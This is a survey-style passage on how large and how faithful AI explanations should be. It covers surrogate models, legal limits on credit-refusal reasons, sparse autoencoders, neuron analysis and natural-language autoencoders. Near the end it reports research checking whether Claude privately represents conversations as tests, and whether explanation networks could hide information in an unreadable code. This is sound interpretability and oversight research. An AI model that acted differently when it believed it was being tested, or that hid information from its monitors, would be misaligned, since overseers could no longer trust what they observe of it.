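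The human experiments don't give a consistent number either. Eight weights were too many for people estimating apartment prices. In the alien experiments, longer rules lowered accuracy on the 2018 medicine questions, but Lage and colleagues found no significant effect with up to ten lines. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate when explanations contained at most eight concepts. Eight items can thus be too many or manageable, depending on whether the reader has to add them up, search through them or recognise them. Official US guidance suggests that four reasons are enough for a refusal letter, but that number wouldn't necessarily suit a heatmap or a diagnostic system.

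Readers usually take longer to use a more complex explanation, especially when they must learn new concepts or combine every part of it. These differences in time can help set a complexity limit for a particular form of explanation and task, but they don't establish a universal limit.

### What people prefer

It is easier to ask people which explanation they like than to test what they understood. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) describes a study of explanations for a schedule that several parties had to agree on. An explanation's length was the number of preferences it mentioned. When people compared explanations with two and three preferences, 64.1% found the shorter one easier to understand. When they compared two with four, the reported effect size implies that about 81% found the shorter one easier. This is good evidence that people like short explanations,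 but the questions didn't test whether anyone understood the schedule better.

The amount of complexity people prefer can differ from the amount that helps them perform best. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested an upper limit of 32 concepts. The largest group of their participants preferred fewer than 16, but accuracy was highest with a maximum of eight. People in the LIMEtree pilot also did better with the explanation they found harder to use. The clustered explanations of flowers and cacti improved people's accuracy but did not significantly raise their confidence or how useful they rated the explanations.

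Confidence can also be high when understanding is poor. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, showed 455 people heatmaps and asked whether an image classifier's prediction was correct. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, close to chance, but averaged 73% confidence. The 78 participants with visual impairments reported more effort and less confidence, yet were no less accurate. Changing the colours didn't affect accuracy, and a colour-blind-friendly scheme didn't close the gap in effort or confidence. Since almost everyone was close to guessing, the test could hardly have detected a difference in understanding.

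Stated confidence was also a poor guide to behaviour in the first apartment experiment. People who saw two weights were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

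People's preferences do sometimes match their performance. The egg cooks felt that they understood the machine better with explanations, and they also cooked more eggs successfully. In the alien experiments, people mostly gave lower ratings to explanations that slowed them down. Lage and colleagues warn that this may partly be because the online workers earned a higher hourly rate by finishing sooner.

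## Setting the size limit and measuring fidelity

Experiments with readers don't point to one best size, so many designers use a default limit. Koriche and colleagues limited explanations to five features in their comparison with LIME, MUSE allowed 20 rules, and Müller and colleagues start with three features per rule. A default makes explainers easy to compare, but it doesn't account for how complicated the black box is. With LIME and L2X, users choose the number of features themselves, but they usually can't tell what one more feature would have added.

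A designer can choose a size limit by fitting the best surrogate at each size and plotting fidelity against size. The curve may have a bend, beyond which extra size adds little fidelity. The designer can also set a target fidelity in advance and take the smallest surrogate that reaches it, or show users the best explanations at several sizes and let them pick.

### Looking for a bend

In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a tool that answers questions about a decision tree, such as what would reverse a decision. The tree can be the model itself or a surrogate for a black box. They tested it on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the fidelity of a global tree at three depths and the average number of counterfactual rules it provided per person.

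| Depth | Fidelity | Disagreement | Counterfactual rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.079 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.060 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.948 | 0.052 | 14.4 |

Where the fidelity curve seems to bend depends partly on how one draws the graph. The fourth level adds 0.019 to fidelity and the fifth only 0.008, so one could say that the curve bends at depth 4. Going from three levels to five raises fidelity from 0.921 to 0.948, but the same change sounds more worthwhile when described as removing a third of the disagreements with the black box.

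Stopping at the first small gain is also risky. In the earlier invented example, where the errors were 0.30, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.09, the second feature reduces the error by only 0.02. A designer who stopped there would miss the reduction of 0.18 from the third.

Fidelity can even fall as a surrogate grows. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) explained classifiers that can give one case several labels, such as the moods of a piece of music. White measured fidelity by AUC, using the black box's labels rather than the true labels. With a separate tree for each label, the AUC on the music data was 0.858 with about three features per label but only 0.764 with about 20. On yeast gene data, it fell from 0.828 with about six features to 0.741 with about 50. White attributes these drops to overfitting, because the larger trees learned accidental patterns in the black box's labels for the training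 cases that didn't hold for the test cases.

White's own method, FLEX (Fisher LDA Explainer), seemed to avoid this problem. It gives each label a list of weights, one per feature:

w = (S + γI)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)

m₁ is the average of the cases with the label, and m₀ is the average of those without it. The matrix S records how features vary together among cases that share a label, combined over all labels. I is the identity matrix, and the constant γ keeps the calculation stable. For an explanation with k features, FLEX keeps the k weights furthest from zero. Its AUC rose with k on all five datasets and reached 0.969 on the music data and 0.964 on the yeast data when it used every feature. White concludes that users don't need to worry about choosing k.

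However, the comparison isn't fair, as White acknowledges. White fitted FLEX to the test cases and scored it on the same cases, but fitted the trees and a sparse linear rival to a separate training set. FLEX's curve therefore can't show the kind of overfitting that lowered the trees' curve. The problem is probably worst for the email dataset, which has 1,001 features and an average of only 64 positive examples per label. FLEX's AUC there was 0.995, but a linear surrogate with that many weights can fit its own cases closely even if it would do much worse on others. Even with this advantage, FLEX only roughly matched its rivals up to about five features, the range that matters most for a short explanation.

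### Five local models instead of 500

The size of an explanation can also be the number of local explanations that someone has to read to understand the whole model. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, generate a large collection of local models with LIME, SmoothGrad or another explainer, then keep the k that work best together. One version of their method looks for the set S that minimises

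the average over all cases x of [min over g in S of ℓ(g(x), f(x))]

where ℓ is the error of a local model g on a case. Each case counts only the error of the model that fits it best. Another version maximises coverage, the share of cases for which at least one model in S has an error below a chosen tolerance. It is also possible to combine the two goals, and equal weights worked well in the experiments. All the versions use greedy selection.

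On the datasets in the main comparison, five models could predict the black box's output for new cases as accurately, or nearly as accurately, as all 500, and sometimes more accurately. The error dropped quickly as k rose to five and then levelled off, so the bend is easy to see here.

Five models can still be a long explanation. The researchers' spam dataset has 57 features, so five linear models could contain 285 weights. Matching the full collection of local models can also be a low standard. On the Adult dataset, a single linear model for everyone predicted the black box's output for new cases better than the full collections did, although its error was within the tolerance for only about 60% of people.

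The minimum in the formula can also make the error misleadingly low. Suppose a lender's model outputs only yes or no. A set of two models, one that always outputs yes and one that always outputs no, would have an error of zero, but the reader would have to know the decision already to pick the right one. In their tests, Seppäläinen and colleagues choose a model for each new case without looking at the black box's answer. They find the most similar training case and use the model that best fits that case.

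### Shallow local trees

State and colleagues also fitted a small tree around each of 100 people and compared these local trees with a global one. All the trees had at most three levels. The last column shows how many people received at least one counterfactual rule from their local tree.

| Dataset | Fidelity, global | Fidelity, local | Conditions per rule, local | People with a counterfactual, local |
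|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.921 | 0.946 | 1.3 | 100% |
| South German Credit | 0.767 | 0.952 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.983 | 0.874 | 2.9 | 100% |
| Default Credit Card Clients | 0.921 | 0.994 | 2.6 | 96% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 0.905 | 0.991 | 1.6 | 80% |

Local trees were more faithful on four of the five datasets, and their rules were shorter than the global tree's on all of them. Three levels therefore seem enough for a local explanation on these four, even where they are too few for a global one.

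Some of these high scores are less impressive than they look. On South German Credit, about a third of the people received no counterfactual. State and colleagues explain that the neighbourhood can be so narrow that the black box gives everyone in it the same answer. A surrogate that always repeated that answer would have perfect fidelity but would not show the applicant what to change. The global tree's 0.983 on Give Me Some Credit may have a similar cause. Few borrowers in that dataset get into serious difficulty, so a tree that predicted "no problem" for everyone would probably agree with the black box most of the time.

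### The smallest size that is faithful enough

A designer can also set a minimum fidelity, expressed as a maximum error, instead of looking for a bend. The designer starts with one feature and adds more until the surrogate meets the limit on fresh cases. With the invented errors, a limit of 0.29 gives two features, a limit of 0.15 gives three, and no explanation meets a limit of 0.05.

Müller and colleagues require complete agreement with the black box on every case recorded so far. Their algorithm, CoBoT (Constructive Box Theoriser), processes one case at a time. In their example, a neural network assigns abalones, a kind of shellfish, to one of three classes using seven measurements. For each abalone, the algorithm works as follows:

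1. It records the network's answer and runs LIME, then keeps the three features with the highest positive weights, or fewer if fewer are positive.
2. It looks up the rules for this set of features. Each rule is a "box" that gives a range for every feature in the set and one class for everything inside.
3. If the abalone lies in a box with the right class, nothing changes.
4. If it lies outside every box, the algorithm tries to stretch a box of the right class to include it without creating a conflict, and otherwise makes a new box.
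5. If it lies in a box with the wrong class, the algorithm breaks up that box and redistributes the cases inside.

The algorithm raises k when two cases have the same selected values but different answers. This never happened in the 4,177 cases, so k stayed at three. The final surrogate had 20 boxes, spread over 16 sets of features, and only two boxes held just one abalone each.

Müller and colleagues describe this as choosing the smallest k that allows complete agreement, but the algorithm never tries one or two features. It also rarely has to raise k when features are finely measured, because exact ties on three measurements are rare. It could keep k at three by making more and more boxes, in the worst case one for every abalone. It didn't do so here, but the rule for k doesn't prevent it. A designer who wants a short explanation would have to limit the number of boxes as well.

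Complete agreement on recorded cases is also weak evidence of agreement on new ones. The update record is more informative, because every abalone was new when the algorithm reached it. Only 187 of them, or 4.5%, required a change to the boxes.

A fidelity requirement can leave some people without an explanation. REASONX lets the user set a minimum confidence. For a surrogate tree, confidence is the estimated probability that the black box agrees with the tree's answer at the end of a branch. When State and colleagues raised the minimum from 0.80 to 0.95 on the Adult dataset, the share of people who received a rule fell from 81% to 70% with a three-level tree. A five-level tree gave rules to more people, but the share still fell from 92% to 76%.

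### Letting the user choose from the front

*Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) computes the whole Pareto front and lets the user choose from it. Its explanations are decision diagrams, which resemble trees except that separate branches can lead to the same node. A diagram's correctness score is the share of sampled cases on which it agrees with the black box. Its explainability score is higher if it uses fewer nodes and the kinds of conditions the user prefers.

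The method turns the search into a logic problem. "Hard" clauses, which every solution must satisfy, define a valid diagram with a limited number of nodes. Each "soft" clause has a weight that is added to a diagram's total if the diagram agrees with the black box on a case, leaves a node unused or uses a preferred condition. A MaxSAT solver then finds the valid diagram with the highest total weight. This diagram must be on the Pareto front, because any diagram that was better on one score and no worse on the other would have a higher total.

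After the solver finds a diagram with correctness c and explainability e, two regions remain to be searched, one with more correct but less explainable diagrams and one with the reverse. The algorithm runs the solver again in each region, with limits on e, and each new point on the front divides its region in the same way. If the solver returns a diagram that is no more correct than a known one with a higher e, the algorithm discards it and tightens the limits. It finishes when no regions are left to search.

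In one example, the black box decides whether an aircraft can trust its camera while taxiing, based on the time of day, the clouds and the starting position. Of three diagrams shown from the Pareto front, one scores 0.61 for correctness and 0.95 for explainability, another 0.94 and 0.71, and the third 0.90 and 0.89. The third amounts to a short rule that the aircraft can trust its camera if it starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, or within 2.5 metres in the morning.

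Many users would probably prefer this rule, which scores 0.04 lower in correctness than the most accurate of the three but 0.18 higher in explainability. A weighted sum would usually select it too, because the most accurate diagram would win only if correctness counted more than 4.5 times as much as explainability. But a user who saw only the winner wouldn't know how little accuracy the simpler rule loses.

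Torfah and colleagues computed fronts for three black boxes, using diagrams with up to seven nodes. Each front had three to seven points. The median time to find a diagram ranged from 1 to 18 seconds, but the slowest search took almost 22 minutes. Larger diagrams would presumably take longer to find, although few readers would want them.

The front also depends on the sample. When the researchers increased the number of sampled cases for a loan model from 365 to 608, the front shrank from seven points to four. It also shrank for the other two black boxes, so some of the choices in the smaller samples may have been accidental. They had calculated the number of cases from the formula

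n = ln(N/δ)/ε

where N is the number of possible diagrams, ε is the allowed gap in correctness from the best one, and δ is the allowed chance of a larger gap. For the aircraft example, with both set to 0.05, this gives 333 cases. But the formula assumes that some diagram matches the black box perfectly. Such a diagram would score 1 for correctness, yet the researchers recommend the 0.94 diagram to anyone who cares only about accuracy, so the assumption seems to be false here. Without it, the formula becomes 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε², which gives about 14,000 cases.

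### Asking for more or less detail

Fanoos (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) lets the user adjust an explanation without looking at scores. The system answers questions about a trained model, such as "when do you move at high speed?", and the user can then ask for a more or less abstract answer. It needs access to the model's internals, so an outsider couldn't use it on a lender's black box.

To answer a question, Fanoos divides the possible inputs into boxes and calculates which outputs each box could produce. It keeps the boxes that could fit the question and splits them for more precision. It then searches a library of named conditions, such as "pole angle high", for a small set that covers the boxes. If the user asks for less abstraction, Fanoos usually repeats the analysis with different settings, such as smaller boxes. More abstraction can mean using larger boxes or merging some existing ones.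 The user can also go back to an earlier answer or ban a condition.

In one exchange about a controller that balances a double pendulum on a cart, the first answer listed four single conditions. The top one, that the cart's position was near normal, covered about 61% of the relevant inputs. When the user asked for less abstraction, the top line of the new answer combined five conditions and covered about 12%. A user who found this too detailed could then ask for more abstraction, without choosing a value of k.

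These percentages measure only part of fidelity, because they show how many of the relevant inputs a condition covers but not how many irrelevant ones. "Position near normal" might also be true of most inputs that are irrelevant to the question. Bayani and Mitsch say that measuring this irrelevant coverage would take considerably more computation. They tested Fanoos on more than 130 simulated conversations with randomly generated questions, so the tests can't show whether people find the adjustments useful.

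### The same surrogate with two different scores

The shape of any fidelity curve depends on which cases the designer uses to measure fidelity. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines the fidelity loss of a surrogate g as

D(g, f) = the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over a chosen distribution of inputs

and then compares it with the loss of a simple reference r, such as a constant:

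skill = 1 − D(g, f)/D(r, f)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the black box, 0 means that the surrogate does no better than the reference, and a negative value means that it does worse. Measuring skill would help with the narrow neighbourhoods in the credit data, where a constant can have high fidelity. (If the constant is perfect, its loss is zero and the skill is undefined, which is itself a useful warning.)

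Burger trained a neural network on two-dimensional points from two interlocking crescents. He fitted a logistic surrogate around each of 50 points near the network's decision boundary, using 3,000 random points from the neighbourhood, and tested each surrogate on 4,500 others. He used the network's average output in the neighbourhood as the reference.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Fidelity loss | Skill |
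|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The surrogates did worst close to the points they were meant to explain. This has little effect on the overall score because few test points are that close. At the explained point, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The explained points were near a decision boundary, which makes the test hard, and these surrogates, unlike LIME's, gave no extra weight to nearby points. But nearby points become much rarer with more features. If the points had ten coordinates instead of two, with the same spread, fewer than one in 500 million would be within 0.3 of the explained point.

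If a designer increases the size limit k while watching only the overall score, most of any improvement could come from cases far from the applicant. The score might also level off while the surrogate is still poor close to the applicant, and the designer would then stop increasing k too early.

Explanations with equal fidelity can also name different features. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people from Adult using LIME's fitting procedure with several ways of generating neighbours. Shuffling the values of each feature separately, which breaks the links between features, raised the average fidelity loss on real neighbours only from 0.0064 to 0.0066, but it changed the most important feature for 20% of people. Even a fresh random draw by the original method changed it for 8%. With k = 1, these people would have received a different reason.

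### Faithful to the model but not to the task

A surrogate can also match most of a black box's behaviour and still miss what makes the black box worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well the best linear surrogate g reproduces a neural network f:

linearity score = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²)/(variance of f(x))

A score of 1 means that the network is effectively linear, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant. For a network that predicted medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92, yet the surrogate predicted people's actual costs less accurately than the network did. When Eshbaugh compared the models' predictions with those costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained on the actual costs, and 0.67 for the surrogate.

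The network outperformed the ordinary linear model by 0.09. The surrogate failed to reproduce 8% of the variation in the network's output, so it could have lost most of that advantage. More surprisingly, the surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model. If the network's errors had been unrelated to any linear pattern in the features, the two linear models would have been almost the same. The network therefore probably missed some linear patterns in the costs, and the surrogate reproduced its errors.

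Fidelity can also stay the same while the surrogate's accuracy changes relative to the network's. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in those areas and in the richest 10%. In the middle group, the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network, with a typical error of 0.72 compared with 0.52. In the richest areas, the surrogate was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.84 compared with the network's 0.93.

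This is a minor concern for a refused applicant, who needs to know how the lender's black box behaves, including its mistakes. It is more serious for someone using the surrogate to learn what drives insurance costs or house prices. That person should also check the surrogate against the real outcomes and compare it with a simple model trained directly on them.

### Limits set by law

For credit refusals, the law also restricts the size of an explanation. In its official interpretation of US Regulation B, the CFPB suggests four reasons as guidance, not as a maximum. The same interpretation forbids lenders that use a credit scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. An explainer with k = 4 could therefore cause a lender to omit a principal reason if a fifth factor counted as much as the fourth.

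The interpretation also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants, and list the factors with the largest shortfalls. The two comparisons may produce different lists for the same person, much as two neighbourhoods can produce different surrogates.

The EU has no recommended size limit for explanations. The Court of Justice's judgment about the Austrian mobile phone customer (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) interprets the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation. It rules out both a bare algorithm and a detailed description of every step. The explanation must still be long enough to make the company's use of the data understandable. The ruling can't be appealed, and it binds the Austrian court that asked for it.

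Our 22-year-old applicant's age, lack of a job, lack of a car and requested amount would fit within the four reasons suggested in the US. The European court suggests explaining how different data would have changed the result, so the lender might also need to include the two counterfactual rules. Neither the US interpretation nor the European judgment sets a minimum fidelity for a surrogate, but a lender that named a factor its model never used would break the US rule, however short its list.

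## Explanations of language models in tokens, learned features and sentences

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A loan application has a handful of named fields, but a prompt can run to thousands of tokens, most of which mean little out of context. If a short explanation lists five tokens from a prompt of 10,000, there are about 830 quadrillion possible selections. The designer of a short explanation must choose whether to build it from pieces of the input, units inside the model or ordinary sentences.

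### Tokens, pairs and spans

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the example of a model that checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a piece of evidence. The simplest explanation scores every token, and the highest scores might go to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". These scores don't show that the model matched part of the claim to part of the evidence. Scoring pairs of tokens can show this, for instance by linking "USA" to "California". Scoring pairs of spans (unbroken runs of tokens) can link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", which is much easier to follow.

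Richer units make the interpretable domain grow quickly. If a claim has 10 tokens and its evidence has 30, there are 40 single tokens, but 300 pairs of tokens and 25,575 pairs of spans, taking one from each text. One method avoids scoring all the span pairs by building a network of links between tokens and running Louvain community detection, an algorithm that finds tightly connected groups. If the algorithm never groups two phrases together, that pair can't appear in the explanation, even if it affected the model's prediction.

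The meaning of the size limit k also depends on the choice of unit. With k = 1, an explanation contains one word if the units are tokens, but ten if the unit is the county example above. Sun therefore tracks all the tokens that the top-ranked units involve, as well as the number of units.

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of such explanations by measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the highlighted tokens lowers the model's confidence, and sufficiency is how well those tokens preserve the prediction by themselves. Suppose a model is 90% confident that the evidence supports the claim. If its confidence falls to 40% without the highlighted tokens, they were important. If its confidence is 85% with only those tokens, they were also nearly sufficient. Both tests are text versions of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion and preservation games, and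 they share the same weakness, because a sentence with half its words missing is unlike anything the model normally processes.

Sun compared the three kinds of unit using two datasets, two language models and three explainers for each kind. No kind was best at everything:

| Unit | Candidates in the 10 + 30 example | Strengths in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 40 | Most comprehensive; easy to comprehend |
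| Pairs of tokens | 300 | Closer than single tokens to the words people marked |
| Pairs of spans | 25,575 | Best on sufficiency; most help in predicting the model's output; closest to the links people marked; easy to comprehend |

Single tokens probably have an advantage in comprehensiveness because an explainer can select the most influential ones from anywhere in the text, while a span has to include every "the" and "in" between them. Those small words may help make a span readable, and they also make the fragment that the model receives in the sufficiency test more natural.

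In the complexity results, pairs of tokens scored as harder to comprehend than pairs of spans, even though they contain fewer words. All of these measures are automatic, including the one for comprehension, and the "reader" who predicts the model's output is a program, so the comparison can't show whether people find spans easier.

For span-based explanations, Sun found a conflict between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations. Neither measure can replace the other, because the document classifiers relied on text such as identification codes, which people wouldn't mark.

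Another limit applies to all three kinds of unit. A language model can answer from its input or from what it learned in training. Sun found that highlighted tokens don't reliably indicate which source the model used, even when they score well on faithfulness. No choice of tokens could fully solve this, because a fact stored in the model's weights isn't in the input and so isn't in the domain.

### Features inside the model

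An explanation can mention what the model has stored or worked out for itself only if it uses units from the model's internal activity. Getting these units requires access to the model's internals, so people who can only send prompts and read replies can't use the methods in this part. That includes most customers of a company that keeps its model's weights secret.

For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The obvious units are neurons, each of which contributes one number of its own, but for years most researchers thought that neurons mixed unrelated concepts. They therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list of activations h as a sum

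ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current token. Most of the z's are zero. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the active features, whose strengths can't be negative. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and a larger error. Some designers fix the number of active features at k instead, so the choice between a penalty and a limit comes up here as well.

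The autoencoder is a surrogate for one layer of the model. One can test it by replacing h with ĥ, running the remaining layers as usual, and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing how features in different layers affect one another requires several autoencoders at once, which could degrade the model further.

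These losses can look small in a research paper. The usual measure of a language model's error is its average surprise at the next token, log(1/P). Bushnaq notes that an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. In the first case, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 22% to 14%, a level that a far cheaper model could reach. Many papers reported "loss recovered", which compares the autoencoder with setting all the activations to zero. If zeros gave an error of 11.5, an autoencoder that raised the error from 1.5 to 2.0 would recover 95% of the loss. In a reply to Bushnaq, the researcher Leo Gao agreed that this baseline gives misleadingly large numbers. (The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to computing power is difficult too, because it needs the right curve relating one to the other.)

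Gao proposed judging autoencoders by how explainable their features are as well as by reconstruction, and defined progress as a better Pareto front between the two. The number of active features only partly measures explainability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation with 50 active features refers to 50 things whether the autoencoder has a thousand features or a million. But specifying which 50 takes about 280 bits in the first case and 780 in the second, not counting their strengths. The larger set can also contain narrower features, so a reader might have to learn the difference between dozens of similar ones.

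#### Going back to neurons

Several researchers now doubt that the autoencoder is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the early evidence of tangled neurons came from flaws in old models and weak tools. A 2023 study of a small language model gave its median neuron a score of 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. (Strong positive and strong negative activations of a neuron count as separate poles.)

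These are preliminary figures from an informal essay, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as "one thing". One neuron started by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees the later phrases as extensions of the first, not as unrelated things. Under a stricter definition, more neurons would count as detecting several things.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful without settling how to count each neuron's functions. They selected neurons by the passages that activate them and by their effect on the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained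 methods did.

Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the original model. But a model of this size has over a million neurons, so a readable explanation would have to leave out almost all of them, even if each had one clear function.

### Why a complete record is a poor explanation

The most faithful account of a model's answer would be a computational trace, a record of every step in the calculation. A model with a billion weights does about a billion multiplications per token, so someone reading one per second would need about 32 years to read the trace for a single token.

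A full trace of a model's calculation is perfectly accurate but a poor explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria. They define accuracy as the probability of the observed data given the explanation, and a full trace gives the model's actual output a probability of 1. But they also hold that a good explanation compresses observations by exploiting regularities, and a trace compresses nothing. A reader couldn't learn from it which steps mattered, or predict what the model would do with a slightly different prompt without running the whole calculation again.

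One of their formulas combines the two requirements:

log(accuracy) − complexity

They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small edit would increase this score. When complexity means length, a trace easily fails this test, because deleting a multiplication that had no effect on the output shortens the trace without changing its accuracy. After many such deletions, further cuts start to lower the accuracy, and the loss has to be weighed against the reduction in length. This is a penalised objective like those in the earlier examples, but accuracy and complexity are both in units of information, so no λ has to be chosen. However, an extra bit of length doesn't necessarily hurt the reader as much as an extra bit of accuracy helps.

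The formula can also have several maxima. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two studies of how the same model performs the same mathematical task. Both explanations seemed valid, but the mechanisms they described were inconsistent.

### Sentences as the interpretable domain

An autoencoder can have millions of features, all unnamed. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore uses a language model to write a description of each one. The reader then gets a sentence, and the set of possible sentences is far larger than any set of rules or weights. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, although nearly all of them are nonsense.

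No solver can search a set of that size, so the candidates are whatever explanations the writing model tends to produce. Word count is also a weak measure of how hard an explanation is to read. "Consistent with swebench task format", an example from Anthropic's work, has five words and means nothing to someone who doesn't know that SWE-bench is a test of programming ability. A clear version for that reader would be several times as long.

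#### Scoring by simulation

Unlike a weighted sum, a sentence doesn't give a number that researchers can compare directly with the black box's output, but they can test it by simulation. A person or a language model reads the sentence describing a feature and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new text. The researchers then compare these predictions with the real activations.

The second row of the table shows a hypothetical feature's response to an invented sentence. Description A of the feature is "words about refusal", and description B is "words about refusal, and the thing refused".

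| | The | bank | refused | the | request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Prediction from A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The correlation with the real activations is 0.75 for A and almost 1 for B, so four more words greatly improve fidelity. A description such as "the third word, and to a lesser extent the fifth" would do just as well on this sentence, so the test needs fresh text. The text must also be varied, because if every example came from letters by banks, nobody could tell a feature for refusal from a feature for refusal by banks. A description may also score badly because the simulator misread it.

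The same idea works for a model's decisions. As in the human tests of simulatability, the reader predicts the decision rather than how strongly a feature responds.

#### Rebuilding the activations from text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations directly, without using features. One language model, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the list from this text alone. The two models train together, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. Anthropic, where the researchers work, explains that nobody can check directly what an activation encodes, so it judges a description by how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from it.

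The success measure has the same form as Eshbaugh's linearity score. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than the average activation. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20–40% of the variation in the activations was lost in translating them into text and back.

This objective does not require readable English, so in principle the two networks could end up using a code that people cannot read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser produced nonsense without preparation, so they first trained it on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A further penalty helped keep the text readable during the main training. The summaries had short paragraphs with bold headings, and the verbaliser kept that style through the end of training. Its interpretable domain therefore has no written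 definition, and the summaries largely determine what it can be expected to write.

To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they altered them and measured the effect on reconstruction. Paraphrasing, reordering the points and translating into French made little difference, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially, and so did rewriting it to remove contradictions. Both changes would probably make the text easier to read, but they reduced fidelity. The quality of the writing also declined during training as reconstruction improved.

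Better reconstruction made the descriptions more informative. Using three Claude models, the researchers tested whether a grader could work out known facts from the descriptions, and performance rose during training on all five tests. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions for that model had the lowest reconstruction scores of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason not to rank explainers by reconstruction alone. The researchers acknowledge that a language model reading only the original prompt would also do well on these tests.

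Stronger evidence comes from editing a description and feeding the change back into the model. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line had a man grabbing a carrot, and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese", converted both versions to activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The second line then stopped ending in "rabbit" about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. So the description reflected something that influenced the output, though some of the new lines were odd.

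#### Plausible and false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and that training didn't make these less frequent. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that isn't in the passage. This kind of error is hard to remove through training, because the name of a related chronicle probably helps the reconstructor nearly as much as an accurate phrase would. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were false.

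Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. These patterns help readers only with claims they could already check against the prompt. Claims about the model's internal state are the main reason to produce the descriptions, but readers can't check them this way, and the researchers did not measure their error rate.

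The researchers could change the situation and see whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They wanted to know whether Claude represents a conversation as a test without mentioning it in its replies. They sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Flags were more common in real tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing tests. The rule is sensitive to grading errors, though, since a grader that was wrong about one description in 1,000 would still flag about 5% of conversations by mistake.

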